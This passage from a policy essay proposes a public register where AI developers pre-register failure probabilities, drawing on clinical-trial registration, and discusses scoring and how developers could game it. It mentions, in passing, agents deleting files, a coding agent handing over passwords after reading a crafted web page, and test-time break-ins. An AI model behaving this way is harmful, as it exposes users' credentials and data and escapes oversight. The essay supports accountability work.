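A register can also conceal a change if researchers can edit their entries. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full edit history of register entries for trials at German university hospitals. In a sample of 292 trials, 55% had changed a main outcome at some point, and 23% had made a major change such as adding or dropping one. In 14% of the sample, the latest entry matched the published paper, so only older versions showed the change. Of the 161 trials with any change, two disclosed it in their papers.

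Some of these changes were small, such as a more precise description of a measurement. The reviewers also often disagreed at first when they compared entries with papers. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, gives a lower estimate of 29% to 37%, or about a third, for the share of studies with a discrepancy in a main outcome. It was not always clear whether the researchers had disclosed the change.

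Some researchers register their trials late or not at all. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that require registration in advance. Of the 181 trials that should have complied, researchers had not registered 21 and had registered another 61 only after the trial began. About half of those 61 were at least a year late.

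Some studies never report their results. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), estimates that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be legally required to post results have posted none. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no fine for any of the eight.

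Registration did not stop people from switching outcomes, but the original entries made it possible to count the switched ones. An AI register would need to lock each entry and keep every version public. The administrator would publish the scores on a fixed date, even if the developer disliked them, and would still score any entry the developer tried to withdraw.

The Gemini entry has a loophole of this sort. The entry becomes void below 5 million sessions, so Google could escape a bad result by reporting low usage. An auditor would have to check the usage figure. Someone would also need the power to make developers take part, since developers publish their own system cards and don't need a journal to accept them. A regulator could require participation, or large customers could write it into their contracts.

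### Too few severe incidents

Severe failures are too rare to provide a useful score. Suppose a developer registers 20 possible severe failures and gives each a 1% probability, when the true probability of each is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none will happen, in which case the developer's estimates will appear to have been right.

Pooling predictions from several developers makes it easier to detect estimates that are too low. If ten developers each registered 20 such predictions, the chance of six or more events among the 200 would be only 1.6% if the true probability of each were 1%, but 94% if it were 5%. Six or more events would therefore show that developers as a group were too optimistic, though not which developers were the most optimistic. These calculations assume that the incidents are independent, which Anthropic's three break-ins during testing were not.

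Abaluck's remedy is to also score more frequent events, such as security incidents short of disaster. Even then, a register would need many entries. Abaluck reports that GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a steady 0.015 in Brier score on a public forecasting benchmark. If the gap between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, an average gap of 0.015 would be twice its standard error with about 400 questions.

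Skill at predicting common failures may also not carry over to disasters. A developer could accurately predict how often its agents will delete files and still have no idea whether one will help start an epidemic. The scores would at least identify developers that can't predict even the common failures.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A developer that registers a 30% chance of a serious failure will probably try to prevent it. If the developer succeeds, the prediction looks too high. A developer that expects this might not strengthen its safeguards, in order to protect its score.

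A conditional prediction avoids the problem. The developer could register a 30% chance of a failure if it releases the model as it is, and a 3% chance if it adds a certain safeguard. The register would score whichever prediction applied and cancel the other. Abaluck's GPT-7 example likewise applies only if OpenAI releases the model without the specified safeguards.

However, the prediction for the version that isn't released is never checked. A developer that already plans to add a safeguard could predict a 90% risk without it, with no effect on its score, and later claim to have prevented a disaster. To test both predictions, the developer could first introduce the safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its customers. That would be reasonable for a mild failure but hard to defend for a deadly one. For severe failures, the register could score only the prediction for the version that was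 released and give no credit for the harm supposedly prevented.

### Easy predictions

Developers could also improve their scores by registering failures that obviously will not happen. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds 36 such failures, gives each a probability of 0.1%, and none occurs. Its average penalty falls from 0.291 to 0.029, even though its original forecasts have not changed.

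Comparing a developer with outsiders removes most of the advantage of adding absurd failures. Outsiders would also give those failures a 0.1% chance, so their average score would fall from 0.313 to 0.031 and the developer's lead would remain 7%. But a developer could still choose only topics it knew much more about than outsiders did, and omit the failures that worried it. The administrator should therefore write a common list of failures and require every developer to give a probability for each. Developers could add their own entries, which the administrator would score separately.

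Chan points out that underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalize underestimates more heavily. But that would give developers a reason to overstate every risk. It seems better to penalize both errors equally and allow for the difference in harm when deciding which precautions to require.

### Sealed entries

Some predictions would help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the fault. For example, an entry stating that a coding agent will probably hand over passwords when it reads a certain kind of web page is close to instructions for stealing them.

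The developer could seal such an entry by giving the full text to the administrator and publishing only the date, the probability and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing a single word would change the code, so anyone could later confirm that the opened entry was the original. The developer should add random characters to the text before computing the hash, or an attacker could guess likely wordings and see which one produced the code. Similarly, the forecasting systems in Abaluck's plan would release only their probabilities and keep the explanations in sealed records for the regulator.

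Sealing predictions makes another kind of cheating easier. A developer could file 40 sealed predictions, wait for an incident, and open only the one that matched. To prevent this, the register would have to publish the number of sealed entries and score them all on the agreed date. If an entry were still too dangerous to publish by then, the judges could read it in private and release only the result.

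### Failures nobody thought of

A list of predictions covers only what its writers imagined. If an agent does something they didn't imagine, no prediction turns out wrong, so the developer's score stays the same even if that was the most important event of the year.

An "other" entry would correct this. In it, the developer would state the probability that at least one incident above a certain severity will fit none of the remaining entries. Williams and colleagues made this kind of prediction in the third hypothesis they registered for GPT-5.4.

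Suppose a developer gives "other", meaning any failure not on its list, a 10% chance every three months, and such incidents occur in six of the eight periods over two years. Its average penalty would be 0.61, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% each time. This would show that the developer had trusted its list far too much, without requiring it to have named the failures it overlooked.

The judges would have to decide what counts as new, and a developer could make this harder by registering very broad failures. An entry for "misaligned behaviour" would cover nearly everything and leave "other" almost empty. But outsiders can easily predict a failure that broad, so registering it would do little to raise the developer's score above the baseline.
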